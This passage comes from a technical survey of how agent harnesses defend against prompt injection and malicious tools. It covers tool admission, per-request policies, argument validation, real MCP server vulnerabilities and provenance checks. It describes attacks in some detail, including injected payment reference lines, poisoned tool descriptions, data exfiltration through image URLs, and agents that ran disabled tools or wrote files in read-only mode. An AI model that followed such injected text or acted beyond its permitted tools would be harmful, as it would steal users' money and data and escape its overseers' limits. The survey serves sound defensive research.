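*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) addresses tools with malicious code. The paper uses eight harmless tools and eight malicious variants of real open-source tools. The variants' descriptions gave no hint of the added behaviour. ToolGuardian gathers four kinds of evidence about each tool, including its description and source code, and converts them into simple facts, such as "this tool can use the network". It then applies logical rules to decide whether to reject the tool, admit it with restrictions, admit it with a warning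 or admit it freely.

The table shows the decisions as the evidence accumulates. Each row includes the evidence from the rows above it.

| Evidence | Malicious tools rejected | Benign tools restricted | Benign tools rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Operating-system calls during a run | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Effects of a run with simulated outside services | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
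| Source code | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

With descriptions alone, ToolGuardian rejected as many benign tools as malicious ones. The third row has the best overall result, an F1 score of 0.86 (F1 falls both when malicious tools get through and when benign ones are rejected). Adding the source code led ToolGuardian to catch one more malicious tool but also to reject two benign ones.

ToolGuardian admitted no benign tool freely at any level of evidence, because useful tools often have the same capabilities as dangerous ones. One benign tool it rejected was a terminal controller, which can start other programs, run code and capture the screen. An administrator may need all of these functions, but an attacker would need them too.

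The F1 score counts restricted admission as admission, so it does not measure the drawbacks or benefits of the restrictions. In the third row, the restricted group contains all eight benign tools and the two malicious ones that were not rejected. The user's protection from those two depends entirely on what the restrictions forbid.

ToolGuardian therefore has a second stage that judges each call against the current task. Network access is normal for a weather request, for instance, but suspicious just after the agent has read private files. This stage classified all 20 test scenarios correctly. Ravindran and Deochake caution that they designed the scenarios together with the rules, so the result mainly shows that the software implements the rules as intended.

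### Offering fewer tools for each task

A tool that has passed every admission check can still do damage if a prompt injection causes the agent to use it at the wrong moment. The harness can reduce this risk by giving the agent only the tools needed for the current request.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested an early version of this idea in 2024. In their tool filter, the model reads the user's request and chooses the tools it will need before it sees any untrusted data, and it can then use only those tools. If the user asks for a summary of their emails, the model might keep only the tool that reads emails, so it couldn't follow an injected command to send one. On GPT-4o, the filter reduced the attack success rate from about 48% to 7.5%.

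The filter did so well partly because many of the user's tasks in AgentDojo only read data, while the attacker usually needs to change something. In 17% of the test cases, however, the tools for the user's task were also sufficient for the attack. If all the remaining successful attacks came from those cases, the attack worked in about 44% of them, which is close to the rate without any defence.

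The filter also fails when the agent can't know in advance which tools it will need, for example when the user asks it to carry out whatever a colleague's email requests. Long sessions, which AgentDojo did not test, are another weakness because an injection could tell the agent to wait until a later request makes the tool the attack needs available.

In the tool filter, the same model chooses the tools and carries out the task. Conseca, the system in *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025), separates the two jobs. A second model writes a policy for each request, and ordinary code enforces it. The second model receives the request, the tools' documentation and context that the developer trusts, such as the user's contacts and file names. It doesn't receive the contents of emails or files, where an attacker could place instructions.

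For example, one user asked the agent to find unread work emails and answer any urgent ones. The generated policy allowed the agent to send emails only from the user's account, only to work addresses and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It did not allow it to delete anything. Each rule came with a short explanation that a person could review. When the enforcer blocks a command, it returns the explanation to the agent, which can then try something else.

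An agent using Gemini 1.5 Pro completed an average of 14.0 out of 20 tasks without a policy and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed 12.2 under a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and none under one that forbade all changes. The security test was much smaller: the researchers planted one email containing a request to forward messages about security problems. The unprotected agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the inbox. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had told the agent to carry out the requests in the urgent emails.

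*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises two objections to Conseca. The first is that a compromised agent can plan around the policy by looking for a harmful action among the permitted ones, so the protection depends on how narrow the policy is. The second is that Conseca assumes the model that writes the policy is safe. This is especially relevant to tool poisoning, because the policy model reads the tools' documentation and treats it as trusted. A poisoned description could therefore influence the policy unless an earlier check has removed it.

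Even a perfectly written list of permitted tools can't stop every attack. Let *A* be the set of tools that the user's task needs and *B* the set that the attack needs. An allowlist that lets the agent finish the task must contain everything in *A*, so it can block the attack only if *B* contains a tool that is not in *A*. For the refund,

*A* = {`list_transactions`, `send_money`}

*B* = {`send_money`}

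Every tool the attacker needs is already on the list. A better model for writing policies would not help, because any list that blocked the theft would also block the refund. To block only the theft, the enforcer has to check who receives the money and how much. The Conseca policy for urgent emails similarly limits the recipients.

### Measuring how often the choice goes wrong

Most of the tests above used fixed attacks, and an agent that scores well against those may do worse when the attacks change. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) introduces LLMCert-T, which measures how well an agent chooses when new tools keep appearing and their descriptions adapt to its choices.

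Each trial starts with a request and a catalogue of 300 tools. A language model adds five tools, a retriever shortlists ten entries, and the model under test, called the selector, chooses one. If the choice is suitable, the first model is shown the selector's choice and replaces its five tools with more persuasive ones. A trial counts as a success only if the selector chooses a suitable tool in all ten rounds. Another language model judges suitability, and it agreed with human judgements in 186 of 200 cases.

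LLMCert-T has five specifications. Each one defines a correct choice and the kind of tools that try to prevent it:

- **Distractor Selection:** the added tools look more authoritative than the right one but don't do the job.
- **Top-N Saturation:** near-copies push the right tool off the shortlist.
- **Privilege Escalation:** the added tools ask for administrator rights that the user does not have, and their descriptions justify the request.
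- **Abstention Trigger:** warnings in the descriptions make the selector refuse, although a suitable tool is available.
- **Intent Shifting:** the added tools do a related job that the user did not ask for.

The result is an upper bound on the true success rate. Suppose that *s* of *n* trials succeed. The one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson bound is the value of *p* for which a result of *s* or fewer successes would have a probability of exactly 5%:

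Σ (from *j* = 0 to *s*) C(*n*, *j*) *pʲ* (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05

Here C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* trials out of *n*. The solution is a quantile of the beta distribution, which most statistical software can compute:

*p* = Beta⁻¹(0.95; *s* + 1, *n* − *s*)

For both Distractor Selection and Top-N Saturation, about 180 of 1,000 trials succeeded. The bound is therefore Beta⁻¹(0.95; 181, 820) ≈ 0.2012, which adds about two percentage points to the observed 18% to allow for chance. If the true success rate were 20.12%, only one experiment in twenty would produce 180 successes or fewer.

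This kind of certificate can show that an agent is unreliable, but not that it is safe. A low upper bound means that the true success rate is almost certainly low, but a high upper bound is compatible with a good or a bad agent. A developer who wants assurance needs a lower bound, which the same trials can provide (about 0.16 in this example). Both bounds apply only to the kind of tools that LLMCert-T generates, and a cleverer attacker could push the success rate lower.

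The table gives the upper bounds for Llama 3.1 8B after ten rounds, with no mitigation and with the most effective of the five mitigations that Yeon and colleagues tried. Higher figures are better.

| Specification | No mitigation | Best mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Distractor Selection | 0.20 | 0.30 (SecAlign) |
| Top-N Saturation | 0.20 | 0.45 (retriever that removes near-duplicates) |
| Privilege Escalation | 0.65 | 0.82 (filter for suspicious phrases) |
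| Abstention Trigger | 0.73 | 0.88 (filter for suspicious phrases) |
| Intent Shifting | 0.75 | 0.80 (SecAlign) |

Without any added tools, the four selectors in the study chose correctly 71% to 77% of the time. Comparing this with the ten-round bound of 0.20 for Distractor Selection exaggerates the effect of the added tools, because the accuracy covers a single choice and the bound covers ten in a row. After one round, the bound was 0.50. But repetition alone can't explain the drop to 0.20, since the bound for Intent Shifting was still 0.75 after ten rounds. The selectors seem much better at detecting a different task than at rejecting a tool described as "official".

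Under Top-N Saturation, near-copies had displaced the right tool from the shortlist in 89% of trials by the tenth round. Yeon and colleagues therefore tried guaranteeing the right tool a place, and tested this on Distractor Selection. The bound rose from 0.20 to 0.43, so the selector still made at least one wrong choice in more than half of the trials, even with the right tool on the shortlist. A company that guarantees a good tool for every job would also need to keep bad tools out.

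The other two mitigations, StruQ and a perplexity filter, were not the best choice for any specification. The gains also shrank when the model that wrote the added tools was told which mitigation was in use. The bound for the retriever that removes near-duplicates fell from 0.45 to 0.24 on Top-N Saturation, and SecAlign's fell from 0.30 to 0.24 on Distractor Selection. No mitigation kept the bound above 0.27 on either specification in this setting.

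Letting the agent retry was more useful. In the one-round version of Distractor Selection, two retries with feedback from the failed call raised the bound from 0.50 to 0.70. Retrying is only an option when a wrong call does no lasting harm, because it cannot, for example, recover a refund already sent through the wrong tool.

All four selectors in the main experiments were small open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters (Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Phi-4), so the figures may not apply to the much stronger models that now run commercial agents. The only commercial selector, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was tested in one side experiment on Distractor Selection, using tools that had been tuned against the smaller models and did not adapt to Gemini's choices. Its upper bounds were between 0.40 and 0.55.

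## What do format checks and sanitisation of tool-call parameters catch?

The refund needs both `list_transactions` and `send_money`, so an enforcer has to permit both tools and then examine the arguments. The simplest way to do this is a format check, which compares each call with the tool's schema. Sanitisation also prevents a value from being run as a command when the tool passes it to another program, such as a database. Both are ordinary code, and neither requires information about what the user wanted.

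### One call through a validator

Suppose the schema for `send_money` requires three parameters. The recipient is an eight-digit account number, the amount is a number between £0.01 and £500, and the currency is GBP, EUR or USD. A validator is code that compares a proposed call with this schema.

*Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear sequence of such checks. Gecko is a simulator in which an agent can rehearse its tool calls before making real ones. It was built for reliability, not security, but the checks are the same. The table applies them to the refund.

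| Check | A call that fails it |
|---|---|
| The tool exists | Names `send_money_fast`, which nobody offered |
| Required arguments are present | Leaves out the amount |
| There are no unknown arguments | Adds `skip_confirmation` |
| Types match | Gives the amount as the word "twenty" |
| Numbers are in range | Gives the amount as −20 or 5,000 |
| Values come from the enumeration (the list of permitted values) | Gives the currency as "BTC" |
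| Text follows the required pattern | Gives the recipient as "Sam" |

The validator checks the tool's name first because it needs the name to find the right schema. Unknown arguments are worth rejecting even when they look harmless, because the tool's code may act on a field that isn't in its published schema.

These checks are only as strict as the schema. If the schema merely requires the recipient to be a string, any text will pass. Developers can gain a good deal of protection by replacing free text with enumerations, patterns and limits.

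On one set of benchmark tasks, Gecko's rules caught every format error and rejected no correct arguments. This is unsurprising, because the rules compare each value with an exact specification. Gecko also uses a second language model to look for values that have the right format but the wrong meaning, such as a company's name where the tool expects its stock symbol. GPT-4o caught 71% of these errors, GPT-4.1-nano caught 69% and Qwen2.5-7B caught 63%. The errors were ordinary mistakes, not attacks. The second model would probably do worse against a hijacked agent, because an attacker may have influenced both the schema and the arguments that the model reads.

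### Rejecting a bad value instead of repairing it

When a value fails a check, the harness can reject the call or try to repair it, for example by deleting unexpected characters or lowering an excessive amount to the maximum. Repair produces a value that neither the user nor the model proposed. If a hijacked agent tries to pay a thief £5,000 and the harness lowers this to the £500 limit, the thief still gets £500. Deleting a forbidden sequence of characters can also create a new copy of it, because the text on either side may join up to form the same sequence.

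Rejecting a call usually does little harm, since the agent can try again. Gecko returns an error message about the faulty argument, and the model uses it to correct the call. Argument checks can also make an agent slightly more accurate. When Zhang and colleagues removed them, the agent's accuracy fell by 1.5%.

A validator can safely convert a date or a file path into a standard form only if it does so before the check and the tool receives exactly the converted value. Otherwise, the tool may use a version of the value that the validator didn't check.

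### Who checks the tool's name?

A model can generate a call to a tool that the agent never offered it, or one that the user has switched off. The model provider's interface, which turns the model's text into a structured tool call, could detect this, and so could the agent's harness, but no standard assigns the check to either.

In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined eight widely used coding agents and found that this gap had consequences. Anthropic's interface did not check the tool's name against the list the agent had supplied, but the interfaces for OpenAI's models, Gemini and Grok did. A harness that relied on Anthropic's interface could therefore receive and run a call to a tool it had never offered. Some agents used their own format for tool calls and did not check the names either. Two of the eight agents ran tools that were supposed to be disabled, and one of these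 agents would write a file even in read-only mode.

Anthropic has since added a safeguard that developers have to turn on. It entered public beta on 14 November 2025 and became generally available on 4 February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025). If a developer marks a tool as strict, the interface lets the model generate only tokens that keep the call valid. Anthropic promises in *Strict tool use* that the tool's name will then come from the supplied list and that the arguments will follow the schema. Because ordinary code restricts the tokens, this should hold even if an attacker has hijacked the model.

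The guarantee has several gaps, which Anthropic's *Structured outputs* sets out:

- A request can contain at most 20 strict tools.
- Strict schemas can't include numerical limits or text lengths, so the £500 maximum for refunds would have to go elsewhere.
- The output may not match the schema if the model refuses the request or runs out of tokens.
- A value from an enumeration may come back with different capitalisation.

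Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* still lists invented parameters and values outside an enumeration among the common errors when strict mode is off. The page on strict mode says developers don't need to validate and retry calls. That advice is reasonable for avoiding crashes but poor for security, because a valid tool name isn't necessarily a permitted one. If the harness leaves a disabled tool in the list it sends, for instance, strict mode will let the model call it. Lee and colleagues recommend that the agent validate calls itself, whatever the provider's interface does, and the reason for doing so still applies in strict mode.

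### File paths that leave the permitted folder

A value can satisfy the schema and still cause damage when the next program reads it. An enforcer in front of the tool often can't prevent this, because only the tool's code determines how it will use the value. For example, the harness can't check where a file path leads on someone else's server. The remedies below therefore belong mainly in the tools, and several published MCP servers lacked them.

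Suppose the banking assistant saves a receipt for each refund and may write only to a folder called `receipts`. A check that only tests whether the requested path begins with "receipts" would also allow writes to a neighbouring folder called `receipts_private`.

Anthropic's own Filesystem MCP server had this flaw. The server lets an agent read and write files in folders the user has approved. In *EscapeRoute*, Beber describes finding the flaw in March 2025, along with a second flaw involving symbolic links. A symbolic link is a file that points to another location, so a link inside an approved folder can lead anywhere on the computer.

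The server looked up where each link led and correctly refused links to forbidden places. But it signalled the refusal as an error, and the error-handling code treated the error as a sign that the file didn't exist yet. That code then checked only the folder containing the link and allowed access because that folder was permitted. Together, the two flaws let an attacker read or write files across the whole disk, and run programs by writing to a location from which the computer starts them at login. Anthropic released a patch on 1 July 2025, three months after Beber's report.

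A sound check avoids both mistakes:

1. It resolves the permitted folder and the requested path to their real locations, following every link and every instruction to go up a folder.
2. It compares the two folder by folder, not letter by letter.
3. It refuses anything outside the permitted folder, and no later code can reverse the refusal.
4. It gives the tool the resolved path, not the original text.

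A new file has no real location yet, so the check has to resolve its parent folder instead, but only in that case.

Many developers get path checks wrong. Lee and colleagues found that all but one of the coding agents they examined mishandled symbolic links leading out of the project folder. They also found an agent that kept its approval setting in a file inside the project folder, so an injected instruction could turn off the requirement for user approval without leaving the permitted area. A path check should therefore exclude the agent's own settings from the permitted area, wherever they are stored.

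A server can also fail to check a parameter at all. Anthropic's MCP server for Git, the program that developers use to track versions of their code, had a setting to restrict it to one project. *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, by the security company Cyata, reports that the server never compared the path in each call with the permitted one, so the agent could open any Git project on the machine. The fix resolves both paths and then compares them, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Server-Git package*. The maintainers also removed a tool that could create a new Git project in any folder, because the server was meant to work only on existing projects.

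### Values that become options or commands

Command-line programs receive instructions and data in the same list of words. By convention, a word that begins with a dash is an option, which changes what the program does. If an agent supplies a value that begins with a dash, the program may treat it as an option.

Cyata found this problem in the same Git server. One of its tools, which compares two versions of a project, passed the version name straight to Git. Git has an option that writes the result of a comparison to a file, so an attacker who controlled the version name could use that option to overwrite files outside the project. The comparison was usually empty, so the overwritten file lost its contents. A prompt injection in a project's introductory page could be enough to trigger this.

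The fix took almost six months. Cyata first reported the path problems on 24 June 2025, and Anthropic classified the report as merely informative the next day. After a second report in July with more serious findings, Anthropic reopened the case, accepted it in September and committed a fix on 17 December.

The fix is a good example of rejection. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, the server now rejects any value that begins with a dash. It also uses Git to check that the value names a real version before running the command. The second check is stronger because it defines what is acceptable instead of what is forbidden.

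A related problem arises when a tool builds a command as a single line of text and hands it to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. The shell treats some characters as instructions, for example to end one command and start another. The remedy is to bypass the shell and pass the program's name and each argument as separate items in a list, so that no shell interprets those characters.

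Passing arguments as a list does not stop a value from being read as an option, though, because the program still receives the leading dash. Developers therefore have to guard against shell injection and option injection separately. One independently developed Git server had both problems. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Cyanheads/Git-Mcp-Server package* records a 2025 flaw in which the server put unvalidated input into shell commands. VulnCheck's *git-mcp-server 2.15.1 Argument Injection via Git Ref Parameters* reports that three of the server's tools did not check for a leading dash.

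### Values that become database queries

`list_transactions` might let the agent search for payments by the sender's name. If the tool builds its database query by joining pieces of text, a carefully written "name" can end the search and add another command. This is SQL injection. The long-established remedy is a parameterised query, in which the tool sends the database a fixed query with a placeholder and sends the name separately as data.

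Trend Micro found an ordinary SQL injection flaw in Anthropic's reference server for SQLite, a small database system. Anthropic had archived the code on 29 May 2025 and planned no patch, although other developers had already copied it into their own projects. Agents make the flaw more harmful, because an attacker can use it to store a malicious instruction in the database, and an agent that later reads the record may trust it as internal data.

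Parameterised queries also can't protect tools that take an entire query as their argument, because they only protect values inside a query. Anthropic's reference server for PostgreSQL, another database system, was such a tool. It was meant to be read-only, but Datadog Security Labs found that it would execute arbitrary SQL statements. For a tool like this, the developer should restrict the database account so that the database rejects every change. A safer design replaces the general query tool with narrow ones such as `list_transactions`.

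### Why lists of forbidden strings fail

A blocklist is a list of characters or strings that a value must not contain. It is less reliable than these remedies because an attacker can get past it with any way of writing something harmful that its author didn't anticipate.

Lee and colleagues tested how eight coding agents screened shell commands. They divided the shell's special characters into nine groups, including line breaks, pipes (which send one command's output to another) and command substitution (which runs one command inside another). Four agents missed at least some of these characters. Two of these missed only line breaks, which was enough to let an attacker add a second command. Two other agents did not check for special characters at all, and the remaining two asked the user whenever one appeared.

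An allowlist is a better starting point, but it can fail if the comparison is too loose. One agent looked for a permitted command anywhere in the line, so a destructive command passed if a comment after it contained the name of a harmless one. The MCP server for the database system Apache Doris had a similar flaw. Its validator inspected only the beginning of each query, according to PointGuard AI's *Three Database MCP Servers Break in Three Different Ways (CVE-2025-66335)*.

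The same value can also be written in several ways. Different versions of Claude encode some characters differently in tool calls, so Anthropic warns developers never to search the raw text. A validator should decode the call before checking its values.

Blocklists also cause trouble for honest users. SQL uses the apostrophe to mark the end of a piece of text, so a blocklist for SQL injection might forbid it. The agent then couldn't search for a payment from somebody called O'Brien. A parameterised query avoids this problem by treating the apostrophe as part of the name.

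Even careful developers make mistakes in this kind of code, so a second barrier outside the tool is worthwhile. Lee and colleagues suggest running the agent in a sandbox, where the operating system limits which files and network addresses the agent can reach. A sandbox takes some effort to configure, and a crude one blocks legitimate work. One of the eight agents used an operating-system filter that cut off all network access.

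### Sending each tool only what it needs

The checks so far protect tools from bad values, but the harness can also protect the user's data from a bad tool by limiting what the agent sends. For example, a currency converter needs only an amount and two currencies, so the harness can stop the agent from sending it the recipient's account number or the user's payment history.

*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* tested this defence against three kinds of misleading descriptions that presented a malicious tool as a normal step in the user's task. The agents ran on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. An attack counted as successful if the agent called the tool and data from the task reached the attacker's server. Without a defence, the three kinds succeeded in 36%, 59% and 61% of runs on average.

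The researchers then intercepted every call to a third-party tool and restricted which fields the tool could receive. No data reached the attacker in any of the three conditions, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. The agents still called the malicious tool in most attempts, so the defence stopped the data leaks without making the models harder to deceive.

The list of permitted fields must not come from the tool's supplier. In another test, the study altered only the notes on a malicious tool's parameters, to encourage the agent to include sensitive information. GPT-5.4 and Claude never sent any, but Gemini sent some every time. A validator would have approved those calls, because they matched the schema the attacker had written.

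A result of 0% is encouraging, but the experiment was small. It covered four tasks, simulated the defence in the software between the agent and the web page, and did not measure how much the restriction would limit the agent in everyday use. The study also reports no tests of attacks designed to get around the defence. An attacker who knew which fields the defence still allowed might persuade the agent to put private data in one of them, especially if it accepted free text.

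Web addresses are especially hard to check because a request for a page can carry data in the address itself. Lee and colleagues stole data from one coding agent through a tool that fetched web pages without asking the user. They stole data from another through a diagram-drawing feature that loaded an image from an address the attacker chose. For fields like these, the harness also needs an allowlist of sites the agent may contact.

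### A perfectly formed theft

A hijacked agent can send money to an attacker without breaking any of these rules. If it called `send_money` with the attacker's real eight-digit account number, an amount of £180 and the currency GBP, every check in this section would approve the payment. The tool is on the list, every argument has the right type and the amount is within the limit. No value contains a hidden path, option or query, and the bank needs all three fields.

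Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Subverting Tool Arguments* that an attacker could make agents fill in values of the attacker's choosing by changing only a tool's description, without touching its schema or code. The stolen refund and the correct one differ only in the account number and perhaps the amount, so an enforcer needs to know where those values came from to tell the two apart.

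## How can a check tell whether a parameter value is one the user wanted?

Suppose a friend sent the user £180 last week. The same week, a thief sent the user a few pennies and put an injection in the payment's reference line with the number of the thief's second account. The agent might then propose refunding £180 to the friend or to that second account. Both calls use `send_money` with a real eight-digit account number. The table shows how five checks would treat them.

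| Check | Refund to the friend | Refund to the thief |
|---|---|---|
| The call matches the schema | Passes | Passes |
| The amount is £500 or less | Passes | Passes |
| The recipient is on a fixed list of payees | Passes if the friend is listed | Fails |
| The account number appears in the result of `list_transactions` | Passes | Passes |
| The account number comes from the sender field of a payment | Passes | Fails |

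The cap and the payee list are value rules, which judge a value regardless of how the agent obtained it. The two checks on the account number's origin use provenance, the record of where an argument's value came from. Only the payee list and the sender-field check block the theft. The payee list would also block an honest refund to anyone new, and the sender-field check needs an accurate record of each value's origin, which is hard to keep when a language model handles the data. (The thief is also a sender, so the enforcer still has to check the recipient and the amount as a pair.)

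### Rules on values

A value rule works best when someone can specify the correct value in advance. A company that pays the same landlord every month can fix the recipient, and no injection can then redirect the rent. A cap on the amount limits the loss from each call but doesn't prevent theft. For the refund, nobody can name the recipient until the agent has read the transactions, so a fixed rule will be either too loose or too strict.

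*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by letting the rules change during the task. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool and can set conditions on the arguments, such as a maximum, a list of permitted values or a text pattern. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows and, like Conseca, returns the reason to the agent.

A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before it reads any outside data. For the refund, this policy might allow `list_transactions` and any `send_money` call of up to £500. Once the agent has read the transactions, the model can propose a new policy that allows payments only to the friend's account.

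Progent treats narrowing a policy differently from widening it. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a change from *P* to *P*′ is a narrowing when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

and a widening otherwise. Progent applies a narrowing automatically but needs approval for a widening. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold, makes the comparison. An injection may fool the model that proposes the change, but it can't fool the solver, so it can't quietly add a permission.

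An update that narrows the policy can still be wrong. In the refund example, the thief's reference line might lead the model to allow payments only to the thief's account. The new policy would allow fewer calls than the old one, so Progent would apply it without consulting anyone and then block the refund to the friend. A safer first policy would allow no payments. Adding `send_money` would then widen the policy, so a person could check the account number before approving it.

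The researchers tested Progent on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though they automatically approved every update that widened the policy, to imitate a careless user. When they kept the first policy fixed for the whole task, the rate was 2.5%, so most of the protection came from rules that the model wrote before it saw any untrusted text. When a human reviewer checked the first policy and every widening, the rate fell to 0%. This review need not take much time, since only 6% of the updates were widenings.

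On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved attack tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of benign tools. Rules on arguments can't solve this problem because the mistake is in the choice of tool.

A value rule also doesn't capture why the agent is using a value. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a colleague's email address in a simulated office. In some tasks, the user wants to write to this colleague. In another, the user only asks the agent to delete a calendar event, and an injection makes the agent send the colleague a message the attacker wrote. A fixed list of allowed recipients either includes the address and lets the attack through, or leaves it out and blocks the legitimate tasks.

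In their comparison, Progent blocked 97.7% of attacks but allowed only 69.2% of benign runs. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Progent because it used one policy per agent rather than a new one for each request. A policy written for the calendar task would not have needed to allow email.

### A trusted destination that changes hands

Another weakness of lists of permitted destinations is that a name on the list can change owners. *ForcedLeak* (2025), by the security company Noma Security, describes such a case. Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for business agents, restricted the web domains from which an agent's output could load images. One of the approved domains had expired, and the researchers bought it for about five dollars.

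The researchers then put an injection in a web form for sales enquiries. When an employee asked the agent about the enquiry, the agent added customer data to the address of an image on the researchers' domain. The rule permitted the request for the image because the domain was still on the list. Salesforce has since regained control of the domain.

Developers can reduce this risk by deleting unused entries and watching for domains that are about to expire. A provenance check might also have helped, because the full image address came from a form that any stranger could fill in.

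### Comparing a value with its expected source

*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) proposes AuthGraph, a system that decides before the agent starts work where each important value should come from. A planning model receives only the user's request and the list of tools. It writes down the calls it expects and gives each security-critical argument one of four source labels. This plan is the first of two graphs. The second records what the agent did, and a checker compares them.

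| Permitted source | Condition | How AuthGraph checks it |
|---|---|---|
| The user | The value appears in the request | A language model compares them |
| A named tool's result, copied | The exact value appears in that result | Text search, then a language model if the search finds nothing |
| A named tool's result, inferred | The value follows from that result | A language model decides |
| Any | None | No check |

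In the paper's example, a user wants a flight and a hotel. A hotel listing contains an injection with a fake flight code, and the agent tries to book that flight. The plan requires the code to come from the flight search, so the checker searches only those results and doesn't find the fake code. The code has the right format and the agent is using the right booking tool, so a check that ignored where the code came from could easily have missed it.

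On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AuthGraph reduced the attack success rate from 40% to 1%, while utility without an attack fell from 79% to 76%. Removing only the check on argument sources raised the attack success rate to 18%. AgentDyn is a newer benchmark of open-ended tasks in which the agent often has to act on legitimate instructions from third parties. There, AuthGraph reduced the attack success rate from 39% to 2%, while utility fell from 53% to 51%.

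In the refund example, AuthGraph would accept the thief's account number. The plan would require the recipient to come from `list_transactions`, and the number appears there in a reference line. Wang and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks in which the right source contains the malicious value, but such attacks don't require breaking into the bank, because many ordinary records combine fields that a trusted system fills in with fields that anyone can write. The label has to name the sender field as well as the tool to distinguish the two refunds.

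AuthGraph also relies on a language model for some of its decisions. In the experiments, text search replaced about 60% of the model calls. For the rest, the model judges whether a value fits its source, and it may judge wrongly if the relevant text contains an injection.

### Learning where values usually come from

Sequeira and Iqbal's Agent-Sentry learns from earlier runs what an agent's normal data flow looks like, so it doesn't need a plan for each request. It draws a graph that links every argument to the request or to the tool results that supplied its value, and notes whether the agent copied, derived or generated the value. Each proposed action then goes through up to three checks:

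1. A classifier compares the action's place in the graph with benign and malicious runs, and allows it, blocks it or marks it as ambiguous.
2. An ambiguous action can proceed if its sensitive values are on a list from earlier benign runs and came from trusted sources this time.
3. A language model compares any action that is still ambiguous with the user's request.

The email to the colleague shows how these checks work together. The address is on the list, but in the calendar task the agent took it from an untrusted tool result. That provenance makes the email suspicious but leaves the action ambiguous, so the decision falls to the language model, which blocks the email because the user never asked for one.

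The researchers built a benchmark of 5,380 recorded runs, of which 2,081 contained a successful attack. Agent-Sentry blocked 96.8% of the attacks and allowed 96.4% of the benign runs. It needed the language model for only 3.1% of its decisions. Its results on AgentDojo and AgentDyn depended heavily on which runs it had learned from. The table gives the figures for a rule-based version of the classifier.

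| Runs used to fit the rules | Attacks blocked | Benign runs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| The same runs as in the test | 94.3% | 95.1% |
| Other runs from AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 93.2% | 87.1% |
| Only runs from the researchers' own benchmark | 95.0% | 79.1% |

The paper's headline figures come from the top row, which is weak evidence of how Agent-Sentry performs on new tasks. The other rows suggest that it still blocks most attacks in unfamiliar conditions but also blocks more legitimate work. All these tests replayed recorded runs, so no attacker could adapt to the defence.

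A more basic weakness is that the agent's own model labels the source of each value, so a hijacked model could give a false source. Agent-Sentry therefore checks that a value labelled as copied from a trusted source appears there, and searches untrusted results for the same value. Sequeira and Iqbal accept that these checks only reduce the dependence on the model. They also expect Agent-Sentry to miss some attacks that look like ordinary data, such as a convincing invoice with the thief's account number in the usual place.

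### Fixed rules about provenance

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) turns each proposed call into a short record with a limited set of possible values. One entry records where an argument came from. Others record, for example, whether the user's task permits the tool, whether the call sends data outside, and whether the agent still needs the user's approval for something. Ordinary code then compares the record with a fixed policy. A bank's policy could block any payment whose recipient came from text written by a stranger, whatever the account number.

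Because the records have a finite number of possible values, a solver can examine all of them before anyone uses the policy. For each safety requirement *S*, it looks for a record *r* and a decision *v* (allow or deny) such that

*r* is a possible record, the policy gives *v* for *r*, and *v* violates *S*.

If the solver finds such a pair, the policy has a gap, and a language model proposes a correction. If none exists, the policy meets the requirement for every possible record.

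This proof covers only the rules, not the records they are applied to. Simple code can fill in some entries, such as the tool's name, but a language model classifies where the arguments came from. If the model labels the thief's account number as coming from the bank, the policy will apply the rule for data from the bank.

ActGov was nevertheless effective in the tests. The researchers developed a policy using half of the attack cases in each benchmark, with GPT-5.5 proposing changes and people reviewing them. They then tested the policy on four models using the other half. On AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded, compared with 3.1% to 6.9% without a defence. On AgentDyn, at most 0.7% succeeded, compared with 3.6% to 11.1% without a defence. The models already resisted most of these attacks, so ActGov had less to prevent than Progent or AuthGraph did in their tests on GPT-4o.

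The policies did not transfer well. The table shows the share of tasks that DeepSeek-v4-pro completed without an attack.

| Policy | Tasks completed on AgentDojo | Tasks completed on AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 76.7% |
| Developed on AgentDojo | 75.5% | 10.0% |
| Developed on AgentDyn | 22.4% | 60.0% |

When the researchers applied a policy developed on one benchmark to the other, no attack succeeded, but the agent could do little of its normal work. A company that adds new tools would probably have to redevelop the policy. The results within each benchmark may also slightly overstate how well the policies work, because the researchers split the attack cases but not the user tasks, so the same task can appear in both halves.

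### When a value's origin gets lost

A search for a copied account number is fairly reliable, because the agent has to reproduce all eight digits. Other values can change between the source text and the call. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) describes three ways untrusted text can affect a call without leaving an obvious trace.

The model may paraphrase text it has read. In one example, a web page contains a confidential patient note, and the agent puts the same information into a memo in different words. A search for identical text finds little or nothing.

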